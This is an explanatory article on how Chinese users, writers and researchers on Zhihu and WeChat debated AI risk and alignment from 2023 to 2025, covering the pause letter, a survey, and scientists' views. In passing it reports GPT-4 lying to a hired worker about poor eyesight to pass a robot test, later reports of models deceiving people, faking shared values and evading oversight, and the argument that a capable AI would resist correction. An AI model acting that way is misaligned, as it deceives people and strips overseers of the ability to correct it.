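# Chinese online debate on AI risk and alignment on Zhihu and WeChat, 2023–2025

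## Zhihu, WeChat and the Western arguments that reached them

Between 2023 and 2025, Chinese internet users, technology writers and researchers debated whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or even end humanity. The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and many of the warnings that followed reached China from abroad, in English. Much of the response appeared on two Chinese platforms, Zhihu and WeChat. Zhihu (知乎) is a question-and-answer site where many users can answer the same question, often at length. WeChat (微信) is a messaging app with more than a billion users. People, companies and publications use its public accounts to send articles to subscribers.

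### The argument and the two appeals

The argument that reached Chinese readers begins with AI companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Such a system could help design its successors, which might lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Developers train modern systems instead of writing their goals line by line, and training may leave a system with a goal close to the one they intended but not the same. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system stays switched on and controls more resources, so a very capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction. People might then no longer be able to correct it.

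"Existential risk" means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. "Alignment" (对齐) means making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity intend. The argument that AI poses an existential risk does not depend on machines being conscious or hating people. Critics can still reject it on several grounds, for instance by denying that AI will become capable enough to pose such a risk, or by expecting engineers to find and fix bad goals while a system is still weak.

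Two short texts brought the argument to a mass audience in 2023. The first was the pause letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Its signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that covered "all key actors", and a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety rules, with independent auditors to check compliance. The signatories did not call for a halt to AI development in general, and they did not mention China. Because the letter combined worries about propaganda, job losses and nonhuman minds that might one day replace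 us, a reader could support it without accepting the argument about lost control.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement proposed no pause, law or deadline, so signatories endorsed a judgement about the danger but no particular remedy.

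### How the two platforms work

A Zhihu thread starts with a question, which any number of users can answer. *Consumer health information needs in China*, a study of depression questions on the site, reports that readers can agree with an answer, share it, save it, thank its author or mark it unhelpful, and can follow the question to be told of new answers. The answer with the most likes or replies appears at the top. *Examining the Effect of Knowledge Seeking on Knowledge Contribution in Q&A Communities* reports that Zhihu admitted users by invitation in its first years, from 2011 to 2013, and sought out IT professionals, before opening registration to the public. It also cites an estimate that about 80% of people on question-and-answer sites come to look for knowledge and only 20% contribute any.

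Zhihu's early users gave it a lasting reputation as a site for young male engineers, though the reported share of women has since risen. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) cites a 2019 count in which 53% of users were male, 33% female and the rest unknown. Zhihu's *2025 Annual Report* states that 59.6% of active users in December 2025 were women and 73.2% were under 30. Zhihu also runs a large short-fiction business, so these totals are weak evidence of who answers questions on AI. The company tells investors that scholars, entrepreneurs, engineers and developers are increasingly answering them.

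*Topology of "China AI"* (2025), an interview by Afra, gives a less flattering picture of Zhihu. The interviewee, H, an anonymous engineer at a large Chinese technology company, called it the only venue left in China for technical discussion, but a "least-worst option", because nobody there makes eminent people answer for what they claim. He had deleted the app after ChatGPT appeared and moved to LessWrong, an English-language forum where users discuss AI risk at length. Afra thought Zhihu rewards confident pronouncements, above all from young male graduates of top universities. These are the impressions of two well-placed people, who offered no figures.

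WeChat public accounts work more like magazines. According to *Activating beyond Informing*, a study of environmental groups on WeChat, an account can have any number of followers and publish articles of any length, but subscription accounts, one of the main types, can publish only once a day, with up to eight articles each time. Mao and Shi-Kupfer describe the writers as mostly "cultural elites": academics, journalists and companies known outside the app. H complained that WeChat has no function for public debate. It is therefore easier to find long summaries of foreign essays on WeChat and arguments between strangers on Zhihu.

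### From an English text to a Chinese thread

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) found 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four English essays on superintelligence. Duff thought the best of these came from AI news accounts on WeChat, particularly AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心). Each has millions of followers, and mainstream sites regularly republish their articles. The liveliest discussion was on Zhihu.

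*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes a race between the United States and China that leads to superintelligence. AI Era published a Chinese summary on WeChat less than a day later. The same article then appeared on Sina Finance, a financial portal, and on The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-owned news site. On 4 April a Zhihu user asked what others thought of the forecast. By 7 April the thread had been locked, with at least 36 answers. This chronology comes from *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025), a LessWrong post covering nine Chinese items from the first days after publication.

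Publishing quickly led to errors. Several of the nine items gave the report's length as 76 pages when it has 71, and according to the LessWrong post, the repeated mistake suggests that writers were copying one another. Later summaries could therefore lack whatever the first one left out, such as the passages on China that AI Era dropped from its timeline. Readers in China could also open the *AI 2027* website without special software, and answers on Zhihu referred to other Western figures in the debate in ways that suggested their writers had read the English original. Hardly anyone seems to have used a full translation. The only one found, attributed to Google's Gemini model, had 105 views.

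### The debate before ChatGPT

Two academic studies looked at what Chinese users wrote about AI before 2021, and at first sight they disagree.

*Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, 2020) uses 140,000 AI-related articles from 2015 to 2018 to compare WeChat with People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper. The researchers combined close reading with topic modelling, in which software groups articles by the words that tend to occur together, and measured tone by comparing positive and negative words. Coverage on the two platforms was surprisingly similar, though the researchers had expected WeChat writers to challenge the official view. Government agencies and technology companies dominated both, and most articles concerned AI's economic potential. The tone was strongly positive, with little critical debate.

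Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched instead for the phrases "AI ethics" and "AI morality", from the earliest post they could find, in November 2014, to the end of 2020. They kept 395 of 1,173 WeChat posts after removing duplicates, advertisements and plain news reports. They kept 124 of 1,123 Zhihu threads, with three answers from each, or 372 answers in total. They then coded each text by hand for who wrote it, which foreign sources it used, whether it treated AI as a risk or an opportunity, and what it recommended.

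| | WeChat articles | Zhihu answers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group of authors | Researchers, 47.1% | General public, 65.3% |
| Authors from industry | 18% | 16.1% |
| Stress on AI's risks | 27.1% | 38.7% |
| Risks and benefits together, or neutral | 37.7% | 35.5% |
| Stress on AI's benefits | 7.1% | 19.4% |

WeChat writers focused on legal and moral responsibility, privacy and biased algorithms, while Zhihu users wrote more about jobs and inequality, some of them in Marxist terms.

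The two studies can both be right, because they sampled different things. Zeng and colleagues included all kinds of AI coverage, such as company news and policy announcements. Mao and Shi-Kupfer chose texts about ethics and then discarded the factual ones, so they were bound to find people arguing about ethics. A few hundred critical essays would be hard to notice among 140,000 articles. The later study shows that a varied discussion existed, but the earlier one shows that a typical WeChat reader could easily have missed it.

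Little of that discussion concerned the loss of control. Mao and Shi-Kupfer classed 9.1% of the concerns on Zhihu and 10.3% of those on WeChat as "concerns for humanity", a category that covered the threat from machines that surpass people, but also loneliness and the loss of human warmth in hospitals and schools. They conclude that Zhihu users stressed the future of humanity more than WeChat writers did, but these two figures do not support that. Their conclusion rests partly on a related category, human autonomy, where Zhihu users often wrote about a self-conscious AI that might manipulate people.

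WeChat authors often cited Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to spread the argument that humans could lose control of AI. Zhihu users seldom cited foreign research and more often mentioned films and series such as *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*. Fear of AI overtaking humanity was especially common on Zhihu before 2018. This was frequently a fear that AI would turn "hostile" or "evil", though Bostrom's argument does not require it to be either. Some replies that would return after ChatGPT had already appeared. Users who knew the technology distinguished existing "weak" AI from a hypothetical "strong" AI, and trusted people to steer its development. One wrote in 2014 that he was not afraid, since civilisation would probably have to move from carbon to silicon to survive.

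The study has weaknesses as a baseline. "General public" included every author who was anonymous or gave no useful description of themselves, so some of that 65.3% may well have been engineers or academics. The Zhihu sample was limited to three answers per question, on a site that ranks popular answers higher. After a joint trial on 20 items from each platform, each author appears to have coded one platform alone. If so, some of the difference between WeChat and Zhihu may come from differences in how the two authors coded.

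Critical journalism about AI did reach a large public on WeChat, but it was about people losing control to companies' existing software, not about superintelligence. In Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?*, one of the researchers describes a study of 23 influential investigative reports that appeared on WeChat between 2019 and 2023. The reporters objected to machine logic in matters such as dating, to apps that turn daily life into data, and to the loss of human agency at work. The best-known report showed how delivery riders risked their lives to meet deadlines set by an algorithm.

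### What censorship hides and what numbers measure

Everything above is based on posts that stayed online. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how platforms such as WeChat scan posts automatically and pass doubtful ones to human reviewers. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist, and his examples concern political speech, such as a joke about Xi Jinping and immortality that disappeared when one WeChat user sent it to another. He has no evidence about posts on AI risk. In March 2018, the national internet regulator ordered app stores to remove Zhihu for seven days over illegal content and lax monitoring. In July 2023, during the debate about extinction, Zhihu ended anonymous posting, which may have made some users more careful.

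Many writers will also have censored themselves, leaving out sensitive material without being ordered to. Outsiders can rarely tell why a passage is missing. It may have been deleted, or cut by a cautious editor or one who guessed that it would bore readers. On Zhihu, material may also be hard to find because the site, by its own account, ranks down whatever it classes as low-quality. Both Duff and *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* consider self-censorship the most likely reason for the cuts they found, but neither could confirm it. The distortion is probably uneven. Criticism of the party or its AI policy is the most likely to be missing, while a post on whether a machine could deceive its makers carries less political risk. Silence on Chinese policy is therefore poor evidence of consent. Explicit opinions on the technical danger are somewhat better evidence of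 what the writers thought, though the platforms also host commentators who are paid to guide opinion.

View counts show only how often people opened a page. By mid-April 2025 the Zhihu thread on *AI 2027* had 155,480 views, 238 followers and some 36 answers, or about one answer for every 4,300 views. We don't know what the readers who didn't answer thought. Headlines can also affect view counts. *The "100,000+ Clicks" Dream Comes True* (Fan, Chen and Lin, 2021) analysed 1,465 posts from two WeChat accounts and found that emotional titles drew more clicks on the one that published news, but not on the one that published specialist knowledge. Neither account was about AI, but AI Era also used an emotional title for its *AI 2027* summary, beginning with "Doomsday Timeline is Here!" A faithful summary doesn't reveal what its editor believes, either. Duff classed 85% of his 61 sources as neutral,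 meaning that they took no position, yet he called the overall pattern one of "serious, sympathetic engagement". His examples show that the engagement was serious, but the 85% figure is weaker support for calling it sympathetic, because it counts articles that expressed no opinion.

Upvotes come closer to measuring approval, but they don't show what readers approved of. *An Adaptive Framework for Generating Systematic Explanatory Answer in Online Q&A Platforms* (2024) describes a Zhihu account filled with answers written by a language model. The answers averaged 5.73 upvotes, more than 79.8% of human contributors received, and one got more than 250. Among the human answers used for comparison, 57.74% had no upvotes. A well-organised explanation can evidently collect votes even when no person holds the view it expresses.

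## 2023: reactions to the pause letter and the extinction statement

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became news in China a week later. At 23:23 on 29 March, a user of FishC, a Chinese programming forum, posted the full text with a translation by the forum's subtitling team. The post, 不二如是 (2023), *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, listed the number of signatures as 1,125. The translation is mostly sound, with a few slips. The signatories wanted systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but the Chinese sentence means that AI's safety should not exceed the range of reasonable doubt. They also wanted oversight of large pools of computing power, but the translation can be read as a request for the pools themselves. The translators rendered "aligned" as 一致 ("consistent") rather than 对齐. The post drew four replies of no more than a few words each, including one user's comment that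 the future looked promising.

Headlines on WeChat were stronger than the letter. The reposting site redian.news has copies of two articles, without dates or the names of the accounts that published them. Both headlines mention a thousand signatures, which suggests that the articles appeared within a day or two of the letter. *马斯克签署千人联名信* announces that GPT-4 is too dangerous and that all AI laboratories must stop research at once. *别让GPT-4再进化!* ("Don't let GPT-4 evolve again!") says Elon Musk led the signatories, but the list of prominent names in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* begins with Yoshua Bengio.

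The body of the first article was more accurate than its headline. It translated the letter's questions about propaganda, jobs and nonhuman minds, and its proposals for regulators, audits and liability. Both articles kept the letter's references in English, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper by Joseph Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, so readers could find the full argument.

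One reader used a WeChat article on the letter to practise English. The reader's blog post, *呼吁暂停训练比GPT4更强大的AI系统*, reproduces the English text and explains about thirty words, including "endorse" and "moratorium". It ends with the view that AI is moving too fast for the rules, so a pause may be a good thing, and that if machines "awaken" as they do in films, it will be too late to think about safety.

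A search from outside Zhihu found no thread on the letter, and there seems to be no study of how Zhihu users responded to it. This lack of evidence does not show that they ignored the letter.

### A survey of 566 people

The best figures come from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). The Center ran an anonymous online questionnaire with a research centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and 566 people from most Chinese provinces had answered it by 4 April. The headcounts below are calculated from the questionnaire's percentages.

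| Position on a pause of at least six months | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pause systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% | 155 |
| Pause all large-model research (six months) | 5.65% | 32 |
| Oppose a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| Expect a pause to have no effect | 29.51% | 167 |
| Not accounted for in the report | 6.88% | 39 |

Supporters of some kind of pause slightly outnumbered opponents, by 33.04% to 30.57%. Very few people wanted the halt to all such research that the WeChat headlines had announced.

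Respondents agreed much more about regulation. Overall, 90.81% said every large model used in social services should have to follow an ethics, safety and governance framework, including 82.66% of those who opposed the pause. Most also expected large models to have a positive effect on society (86.04%) and on themselves (84.1%). People in psychology and cognitive science were the most likely to expect harm to society, at 23.52%.

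Those who wanted a pause cited opaque models, misuse, unemployment, weak regulation, loss of control and threats to human existence. Some asked what people should do if a model became conscious, and some feared enslavement or the destruction of the world. Opponents thought that the benefits outweighed the harm, or that China could develop and regulate AI at the same time. Respondents who expected the appeal to have no effect said that nobody would really stop, and one called it "just a show". A few thought large models were overrated and did not want the state to favour them with investment.

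The report first gives 45.71% as the share of the pause's opponents who work on large models, then as the share of people working on large models who opposed the pause. The second version is almost certainly right, because no whole number of people out of 173 opponents gives 45.71%, but 32 out of 70 does. A group of 70 also fits the 81.43% of practitioners who supported mandatory frameworks, which is 57 out of 70. People whose work a pause would have interrupted were thus much more likely than average to oppose it, though more than 24% of them still supported one.

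The survey shows that educated, interested people in China disagreed about the pause at the time, and that some already had extinction in mind. It does not measure Chinese public opinion, because the respondents selected themselves, within a week of the letter becoming news, and 85.16% had already used products based on large models. The report's first author, Zeng Yi, had signed the letter. The survey's question on frameworks was also easy to agree with, since it mentioned no drawbacks and "safety" could mean anything from privacy to extinction.

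### Signatories, companies and the state press

Zeng, who directs the AI ethics centre at the Academy's Institute of Automation, explained in a newspaper interview why he had signed the letter (Shen [沈], 2023, *对话曾毅*). Companies were rushing to build large models, he said, but few of them talked about preventing harm, and a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. He thought six months was too short to deal with the problem but better than no preparation at all.

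Other signatories had different worries. According to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, Cai thought that people had only "a couple of years" before AI outgrew them, and that they could not simply pray for its compassion. Zhang wanted better coordination between big companies and did not agree with everything in the letter. Alfonso Ngan, an engineering dean at the University of Hong Kong, talked mainly about homework and assessment.

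Two scholars backed the warning in Cao (曹), *一封联名公开信引爆科技圈!AI竞赛,踩刹车还是踩油门?*, an article in the Chinese edition of Global Times. Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wanted a "slow science" strategy, and Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University suggested learning from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The article also quotes Xie Minxi, founder of the safety organisation Concordia AI (安远AI), who was more measured. He accepted that models like GPT-4 could create great value and that people should not reject them out of fear of the risks. But he thought that once a risk was grave enough, preventing it had to take priority over balancing it against innovation.

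Executives at Chinese technology companies wanted AI development to continue. Du Lan of the speech-technology company iFlytek said on 30 March that nobody could stop or reverse a technology once it had advanced (China Daily, 2023). Shen Dou of Baidu, which had just launched its own chatbot, told Chinese companies to act quickly instead of thinking too much. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, made the most detailed case in a Weibo post, which Liu (2023) summarised in *360 Security Group founder says it's too early to worry about risks*. Zhou argued that failing to develop large language models was the greatest security risk, because they would raise productivity and national competitiveness. He also said it was too early to worry because Chinese companies were about two years behind GPT-4.

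Zhou's second point does not count against the letter, because if Chinese companies needed two years to reach GPT-4, a six-month halt to anything more powerful would have given them time to catch up without interrupting their work. He may have expected a longer pause, or he may have been defending the general idea of racing ahead, since 360 was building its own model. The sociologist Gu Jun made the same argument about China's position in a Shanghai newspaper column (Lu, *'Good swimmers are more likely to drown.' Have we created a monster?*). He said China still had to improve its algorithms, data and computing power before it discussed a suspension. Gu had no commercial reason to say so. He also thought that humans would probably create silicon-based life as part of natural evolution, much as a Zhihu user had suggested in 2014.

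State media published both sides, so editors evidently had room to choose one, at least in the first week. Global Times' *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) carried Zhou's views and those of a quantum researcher, Jin Xianmin, who objected to any call to halt technology. The broadcaster CGTN's *AI experts disown Musk-backed GPT pause campaign citing their research* (2023) passed on a Reuters report about four experts unhappy that the letter had cited their work. China Daily's commentary *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), published on 3 April, supported a suspension as the only way to keep such systems from becoming uncontrollable. The print version credits Beijing News, another newspaper. In the online version, China Daily added a photograph captioned with the statement that leading Chinese technology companies did not want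 a pause.

### Does a machine need a self to escape control?

Some academics were also calm because they believed that GPT-4 and similar models have no self. In his interview with Shen and the accompanying article, Zeng argued that a model has no concept of "I", so it cannot tell itself from others, take another person's point of view, feel empathy or truly understand emotion. He said it only connects pieces of text. In the same article, Zhang Weiqiang of RealAI, a safety company that grew out of Tsinghua, said that when a model produces nonsense, people should see it as a technical defect, not self-awareness.

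The argument that humans could lose control of AI does not depend on machines having a self, so that could all be true without making the models safe. A chess program blocks its opponent's plans without being aware of anything, because blocking them helps it win. A far more capable system could resist being switched off in the same way.

In Cao's article, Zhu Songchun, head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compares language models to parrots and says that people must define every task for them. A sceptic could similarly argue that a system without a self has no goals of its own. This is a better objection because it concerns what the models could do, but a system can also cause trouble in the way it carries out a task. Lu recounts a case from OpenAI's technical report in which GPT-4, working on a task people had set, needed a human worker to solve a test meant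 to keep robots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model made up the lie that it had poor eyesight. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) cites later reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of systems that deceived people to reach an objective, pretended to share human values or got around oversight. None of these findings depends on whether the systems were conscious, and the paper calls the evidence for catastrophic risk inconclusive but growing.

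Although Zeng thought AI lacks a self, he still worried that people would hand decisions to a tool that cannot bear responsibility for them. People could lose control this way even if the machine had no ambition. Zhang, too, described current models as black boxes whose output even their developers cannot predict.

The academics were answering a fear that people really had. The blogger wrote of machines awakening, some survey respondents worried about conscious models, and Zhihu users had discussed self-conscious AI for years. But the claim that GPT-4 is not conscious doesn't answer the letter's question about nonhuman minds that might surpass and replace us. Shen translates that question in the article, and then writes that the signatories' real concern was that AI would dissolve the meaning of human existence, not that it would overtake human intelligence.

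By then Liang sounded more relaxed. On 12 May he told the newspaper that there was no need to worry too much, because people had always adapted their rules to new technology, as they had with cars. He pointed to draft rules on generative AI that China's internet regulator had issued on 11 April, which covered reliable training data, the labelling of AI-generated content and liability for harm. Such rules could reduce fraud and false information, but they would not by themselves show whether a more capable model could be corrected.

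### The quarrel on LessWrong

Some people abroad took such rules as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to limit AI. In April 2023 a LessWrong user called Lao Mein, who said he lived and worked in China, told them that they did not understand the country. He wrote that people there were talking about how much worse Baidu's chatbot was than ChatGPT, and that nobody was discussing the guidelines. He added that a statement in some Peking University paper did not mean the intelligentsia took AI risk seriously. The Chinese AI safety forums he had found were mostly full of expatriates repeating Western ideas in English, and he knew of one group doing technical alignment work, funded by its founder.

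Several readers objected to Lao Mein's post. One complained that it contained almost no evidence, such as articles from Chinese newspapers, and asked for links. Another, who had not lived in China since 2015, thought Lao Mein had described only one part of a very large country. *Sanlian Lifeweek* (三联生活周刊), a Chinese magazine, had recently interviewed this commenter about AI safety. The commenter reported that the interview had over 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments, and that a few interested readers had got in touch. A third had co-written an article on existential risk that a Chinese academic newspaper published in early March, before the pause letter, but even he thought the subject was probably still mostly unknown in China.

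Lao Mein narrowed the disagreement in later comments, writing that AI safety was not a strange idea in China. People talked about it, thought it over briefly and mostly forgot it. When he raised it with colleagues, they usually found it interesting, said they might change jobs if a company paid well for such work, and went back to what they were doing. His claim was that almost nobody acted on the argument, not that Chinese people had never heard it or that they rejected it. The 100,000 views cannot refute that claim, but they do show that a Chinese magazine could find a large audience for the subject, which his post gave no reason to expect.

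Lao Mein's own evidence was a handful of conversations and a look at some forums. In a follow-up, *AI Safety in China*, he guessed that 10 to 20 people in the country had jobs in the field, most of them expatriates, and that fewer than ten worked on technical alignment. The founder of the small group he had mentioned confirmed in a comment on the first post that a lack of money was slowing its research. Lao Mein had also joked about a proposal to translate a piece of fan fiction popular on LessWrong into Chinese, and a commenter told him that a translation already existed and had good reviews.

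### The extinction statement

Under the follow-up, someone asked Lao Mein whether the extinction statement changed his view, now that some "big names from China" had signed it. The thread contains no answer.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Zeng Yi as a signatory of both texts. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, and it chose its examples to show that China would cooperate. In July 2023 Zeng told the United Nations Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people. This went well beyond his May interview, which was mostly about false information, responsibility and the speed of development. At the same briefing China's ambassador,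 Zhang Jun, compared AI that escapes regulation to a runaway horse and wanted humans to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". His remarks do not imply a belief in superintelligence, and MIRI does not connect his speech with the extinction statement.

Singer and colleagues give the Chinese signatures more weight. Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents, they argue that the senior Chinese figures who signed the statement or attended the AI safety summit in Britain that November helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though it ranked below economic growth. This is compatible with much of what Lao Mein had written. He thought that Beijing listened mainly to Chinese experts, and that those experts did not yet see a real problem. A few prominent signatures could therefore matter to officials even if most engineers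 gave the statement little thought.

*Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu et al., 2024), a Chinese-language overview from Peking University written partly for beginners, quotes the extinction statement in its abstract as a reason to study alignment. It is much harder to establish how Zhihu users and WeChat writers responded, because the evidence includes no thread or article about the statement from either platform, and nobody appears to have repeated the April survey after the statement was published.

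## Late 2023 to 2024: what alignment meant to Chinese commentators, and why many doubted the danger

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. Shixin (世昕), writing for the Chinese media outlet Ciwei Gongshe (刺猬公社), reported that Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, told Altman of the decision in a video call. Five days later OpenAI announced Altman's return. Outsiders did not know exactly why the board had acted, so commentators could interpret the events to fit their existing views of AI companies.

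Many people treated Sam Altman's dismissal and return as entertainment. Shixin called it a "palace struggle" (宫斗), and Global Times' *Chinese netizens let their imaginations run wild as Sam Altman returns* (2023) collected jokes from Weibo, a microblogging site, including a remark that even Netflix couldn't have written the plot. Others saw a quarrel about safety. Fortune China (2023) wrote that several reports attributed the dismissal to fears about AI, and contrasted "accelerationists", who welcome the technology, with "doomers" (末日论者), who think it threatens human existence. *OpenAI:效率与安全的艰难抉择*, a blog post of 19 November 2023, found it encouraging that there really was a "line" and that some people were willing to guard it.

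In a third reading, the quarrel was only about business. Drawing on The Economist, Ding and Chen (丁雅栀, 陈子帅) of Global Times' Chinese edition divided the industry into a "prosperity camp" (繁荣派) and an "establishment camp" (建制派). The establishment camp feared an existential risk, but its Chinese name suggested rich incumbents. Liang Huaixin, an international relations scholar in Beijing, told the newspaper that large companies such as Microsoft stress control because they have big businesses to protect, while start-ups play down the risks because they need to grow fast. He thought Chinese companies took a more balanced approach, helped by the government's rules on generative AI. His explanation does not fit the crisis very well, since the article put Microsoft in the cautious camp but opened with the news that Microsoft was hiring Altman. A warning can also be true even if the company giving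 it has a commercial motive.

### What should AI align with?

Alignment was already a familiar subject in China before the crisis. Chao Liu (2023), a psychologist at Beijing Normal University, wrote in June that discussion of "values alignment" was very active, and that the purpose of alignment was to prevent strong AI from causing a catastrophe. Xiong (2023), in *Large Language Model Alignment*, a Chinese-language overview, accepted two claims on which the Western argument depends. One is orthogonality, the idea that a system at any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The other is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources. Xiong concluded that developers had to combine intelligence with goodness, and that work on goodness was lagging.

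After the crisis, Professor Liu Yongmou asked in an article for the WeChat account Social Sciences Weekly whether alignment was necessary at all. An AI practitioner answered him in February 2024 with the essay *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment*. In the essay, GPT-4 summarized the article and wrote a first reply, and the practitioner then added personal reflections. The English version is a machine translation. What follows is therefore a good guide to Liu Yongmou's arguments but not to his wording.

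Liu Yongmou doubted that anyone could say what AI should align with, because human values differ and keep changing. Liu also argued that some machines should not follow human values at all. A robot pet dog, for example, should behave like a pet dog. GPT-4's reply was that people who disagree about much can still share basic principles. The essayist objected instead that Liu had no consistent definition of alignment and had borrowed one from a book published in 2020, before the boom in large language models.

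He also feared that if AI had to act by human rules, people would adapt to machines and become more mechanical. GPT-4 answered that alignment is supposed to leave decisions with people, for example by having a system ask for guidance when it is unsure. This answer describes the aim of alignment but doesn't address how living with aligned systems affects people. The essayist took the worry more seriously but blamed the authorities, arguing that censors and schools would adopt language models and the people under them would change their behaviour to suit. Each change would make the next one easier.

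The essayist largely agreed with Liu Yongmou that only humans should make the rules, but asked how muddled rule-makers could produce good rules for AI. The essay called it lazy and unrealistic for China's draft regulations to order companies to correct their models by a deadline. It appeared on a personal GitHub site rather than WeChat, which may be why such direct criticism of policy is still online.

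Finally, Liu Yongmou suggested that the OpenAI crisis might have been a high-quality publicity stunt. Neither GPT-4 nor the essayist replied to this, but later events count against it. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's "Superalignment" team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI soon disbanded the team, as Wang Huanchao recounts in *Value alignment is a pseudo-concept* (2026). So the company did have an internal dispute about safety, whether or not it caused Altman's dismissal.

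The essayist defines alignment in six levels. At the first, a program follows rules that people wrote and checked. At the second, people can explain a model well enough to control its answers. The model behaves like a human at the third level, reasons like one at the fourth, and becomes a fully rational being at the fifth. At the sixth, its reason exceeds ours, and it has to explain itself to us. From the third level upwards, "alignment" mostly means resembling a human mind, so a more capable system counts as better aligned. But safety researchers worry that a system could reason as well as a person and still pursue the wrong goal.

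Under this definition, the essayist's doubts about alignment were doubts about capability. The essayist argues that language cannot describe the world completely and that a written proof does not record the moment of insight that produced it, so a model trained on text would only look rational. Half in jest, the essayist gave OpenAI a lead of ten years at most. The argument was a weak reason for calm, since later the same year OpenAI released o1, the first of a new generation of models trained to reason.

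Other writers repeatedly asked whose values AI should follow. In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, submitted in March 2024, Xia wanted to replace alignment with "value symbiosis", based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition between people and AI. Xu Yingjin (徐英瑾) argued in *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* that alignment is difficult because groups of people disagree. An aligned system would have to protect harmless cultural preconceptions and filter out harmful prejudice, which Xu thought language models such as DeepSeek could not do.

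Two papers from 2026 go further. *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, by Sun and Wang, describes a "reverse value alignment" that begins with deception about values and ends with machines colonising people, a darker version of Liu Yongmou's fear. Wang Huanchao, a researcher at the technology company Tencent, wrote in 2024 that alignment was a challenge to approach with development in mind. In his 2026 paper, he thinks the concept has failed and argues that a few private companies on the American West Coast are "ghostwriting" values for humanity, which never agreed to them.

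The ghostwriting complaint has merit, but it concerns who chooses an AI system's goal, while the argument about losing control concerns whether developers can reliably give a very capable system any goal at all. A reader could accept everything Wang Huanchao says about American companies and still fear that those companies will lose control of their systems. Wang dismisses that fear for a different reason, writing that superintelligence may never arrive and that the idea of it distracts people from present risks.

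### Three scientists who saw a danger

Some of China's most senior AI researchers said publicly that advanced AI could be dangerous. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* (2026) follows the statements of three of them over several years. They made many of these statements in speeches to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted the speeches in English, so the statements were probably not meant mainly to reassure foreigners.

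Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), was hopeful at first. In 2015 he wrote that nothing fundamental prevented machines from surpassing the human brain, and that a "super brain" might be less narrow-minded than people, though he did not know whether it would be an angel or a devil. In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper on the security risks of AGI. They named three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine consciousness that nobody can control.

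Huang signed the pause letter in 2023. In a mid-2025 interview, he said that work on defences should speed up while AI development continues, comparing this to building a stronger shield rather than blunting a sharp spear. He did not withdraw his support for the pause, and he credited the letter with delaying GPT-5. That is implausible, given how many other models OpenAI had released since the letter. He also wanted investment in dealing with risks to match investment in development, but doubted it would. BAAI has not produced much safety research.

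Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who helped found the field of AI in China, said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when robots approached human intelligence, but had already lost control of rudimentary ones. At the time he was worried about deepfake fraud and dismissed the idea that people would use AI to make weapons. In 2023 he recommended thorough evaluations as part of designing autonomous systems. He has also warned several times that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that AI with "subjective consciousness" could bring catastrophe. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* takes this phrase to mean long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan, so on that reading Zhang's warning does not require a machine to feel anything. Zhang is also chief scientist at the safety company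 RealAI, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject.

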